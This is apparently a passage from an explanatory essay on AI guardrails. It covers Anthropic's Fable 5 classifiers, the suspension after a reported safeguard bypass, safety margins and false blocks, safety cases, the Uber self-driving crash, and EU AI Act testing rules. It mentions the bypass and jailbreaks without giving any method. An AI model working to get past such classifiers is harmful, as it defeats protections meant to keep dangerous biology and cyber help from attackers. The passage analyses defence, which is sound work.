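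The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, other, less capable models could produce the same results that the bypass had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

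The same post explains why Anthropic had made the guardrail so broad. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only something harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the four-option comparison, a safety margin could reduce the average harm from a miss as well as the number of misses, which would strengthen the case for the broad guardrail. Whether it does depends on where the misses fall, because a universal jailbreak would get past the whole margin.

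The suspension shows that the comparison also leaves out the regulator's judgment. A company may decide that its guardrail is good enough to release the system, but a regulator may treat the first known miss as much more serious than the company did. During the suspension, customers who had moved their work to Fable 5 lost access for almost three weeks.

### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products, according to its own tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for allowed and forbidden content, with advice from inside and outside experts, and then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer far more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then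 the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without miss rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much, if any, came from accepting more risk.

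The broad guardrail in the four-option comparison makes 200,790 blocks, 990 of them correct. Suppose engineers cut its blocks by 85% and it still stops the same 990 violations. If a miss costs $50,000, the system's value rises from $299,200 to about $469,900. Four additional misses would lower recall from 99% to 98.6% and more than cancel that gain, and a test with a few hundred violations would be unlikely to detect the drop. These figures are invented, and the real ones for biology are unknown, but they show why a company that reports fewer false blocks should also report misses.

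Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the 85% figure and adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It also quotes a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A false block can therefore make users less willing to rely on a model, in addition to stopping a legitimate request.

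Anthropic kept its broad approach even after improving the classifiers. Fable 5.1, released in September, has stronger cyber abilities, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, though with fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity. It also says that Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before the model has answered, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic chose these categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates, but it doesn't state those rates.

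The fallback model can eventually need a guardrail of its own. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Opus 5.5's biology classifiers, which are similar to Fable 5's and send requests back to Opus 5. A company that uses this method has to keep running an older model that is good enough for honest users but too weak for dangerous work.

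Fable 5 was available for about 40 of the 59 days between its launch and the August announcement. If Anthropic had waited for the new biology classifier, most users would have lost those 40 days of access. Without live traffic, the delay might have been longer, because Anthropic also uses the data it retains from that traffic to find false blocks. Whether the early release was worth the risk depends on how much misuse got through in that time, which nobody has published.

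### Acting before the evidence is complete

The four-option comparison assumes that the company knows how much harm a miss would do. In May 2025 Anthropic didn't know whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, was capable enough to need ASL-3, the stricter of the two safety levels it had defined. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company turned on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. The protections included classifiers aimed at a narrow range of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights.

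The comparison supports this kind of caution, since a company can justify paying for more protection before it has proved that the danger is real. Suppose the company believes that a miss probably costs $500 but might cost $50,000. The narrow guardrail stops being the best option once the chance of the higher cost exceeds about 3.3%. At a 10% chance, a miss costs $5,450 on average, which makes the broad guardrail worth $744,700 and the narrow one $444,010.

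Anthropic's precaution in 2025 was easier to accept than the one in 2026 because the newly activated classifiers covered few subjects. The company could also learn from running them before it was sure it needed them. With Fable 5, it extended the guardrail to most of biology and chemistry, which inconvenienced ordinary users much more.

In September 2026 OpenAI argued for a requirement that would apply earlier, during training. Developers would have to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. A developer that couldn't make this argument would have to stop training, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

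A requirement that applies during training covers risks that a release decision does not. A developer that holds back a model may still run it internally, and a thief could steal it. A guardrail on the public product reduces neither risk. The four-option comparison also omits them, because it values holding the system at zero on the assumption that a system nobody uses does no harm.

A safety case also has weaknesses. The developer would have to argue about abilities the model may gain only later in the training run. A company that trains the model, writes the argument and judges whether it is good enough has the same conflict of interest as an engineer who decides when to turn on a detector they built. An outside reviewer with the power to say no would help, but would need access to a lot of confidential evidence.

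### Does partial protection create false assurance?

The argument for releasing a system with an imperfect guardrail is that partial protection is better than none. In the comparison, the narrow guardrail prevents 900 of 1,000 violations and is worth having whenever a miss costs more than about $11. A team that waits for a perfect guardrail will never release its system, and other people may release unguarded ones in the meantime.

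Critics reply that this comparison assumes nothing else changes. People who know about a guardrail may drop other precautions, much as a manager might end manual approvals after seeing a stub on a list of finished features. Suppose a company has no guardrail, but its staff check every action and catch 95% of violations, missing 50 out of 1,000. If the company replaces the staff checks with the narrow guardrail, it misses 100. If it uses both and their errors are independent, it misses only five. The same guardrail can therefore double the number of misses or cut it by 90%, depending on whether the company keeps the staff checks.

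This argument can be tested against a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, described the car's protections in its 2019 report.

The car, a Volvo, came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

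Uber had also restricted its own system's emergency braking. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such emergencies to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator had a chance to take over. After the delay, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the system wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce a crash's severity. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

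The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It seldom checked the camera recordings that could have shown whether operators were watching the road.

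The crash supports part of the false-assurance argument, because each protection made the other look less necessary. Uber's engineers could justify switching off or delaying automatic braking because an operator was there to brake, but the company did little to check that the operator was paying attention. The operator had watched the car drive itself without trouble many times, which made it harder to stay alert.

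However, the crash is poor evidence that an imperfect guardrail is worse than none, because Volvo's standard braking, which was turned off, was itself an imperfect guardrail. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking turned on and found that the car would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour, compared with 39 in the real crash. Volvo had an interest in the result. Uber later changed its cars so that Volvo's braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving, removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in each car.

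A company should release a system with partial protection only if its other precautions stay in place. For the refund agent, the company could list the manual checks the guardrail is meant to replace and remove each one only after the guardrail has passed tests for the same violations. It should also tell the staff who rely on the guardrail what it doesn't cover.

### What EU law requires companies to test

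The EU's AI Act requires providers to test systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, before putting them on the market or into service. The tests must use measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no general maximum for false blocks or missed violations.

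These duties don't apply yet. A law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that also decided whether customers could get credit might.

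The Act also lets providers of the listed high-risk systems test them on real people before release. A trial can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six months. In most cases an authority has to approve the plan and the people involved have to consent. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which resembles the requirement that a guardrail's early blocks be easy to undo.

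Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers have had to evaluate these models, including by having people attack them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to report a model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office by the time they release the model.
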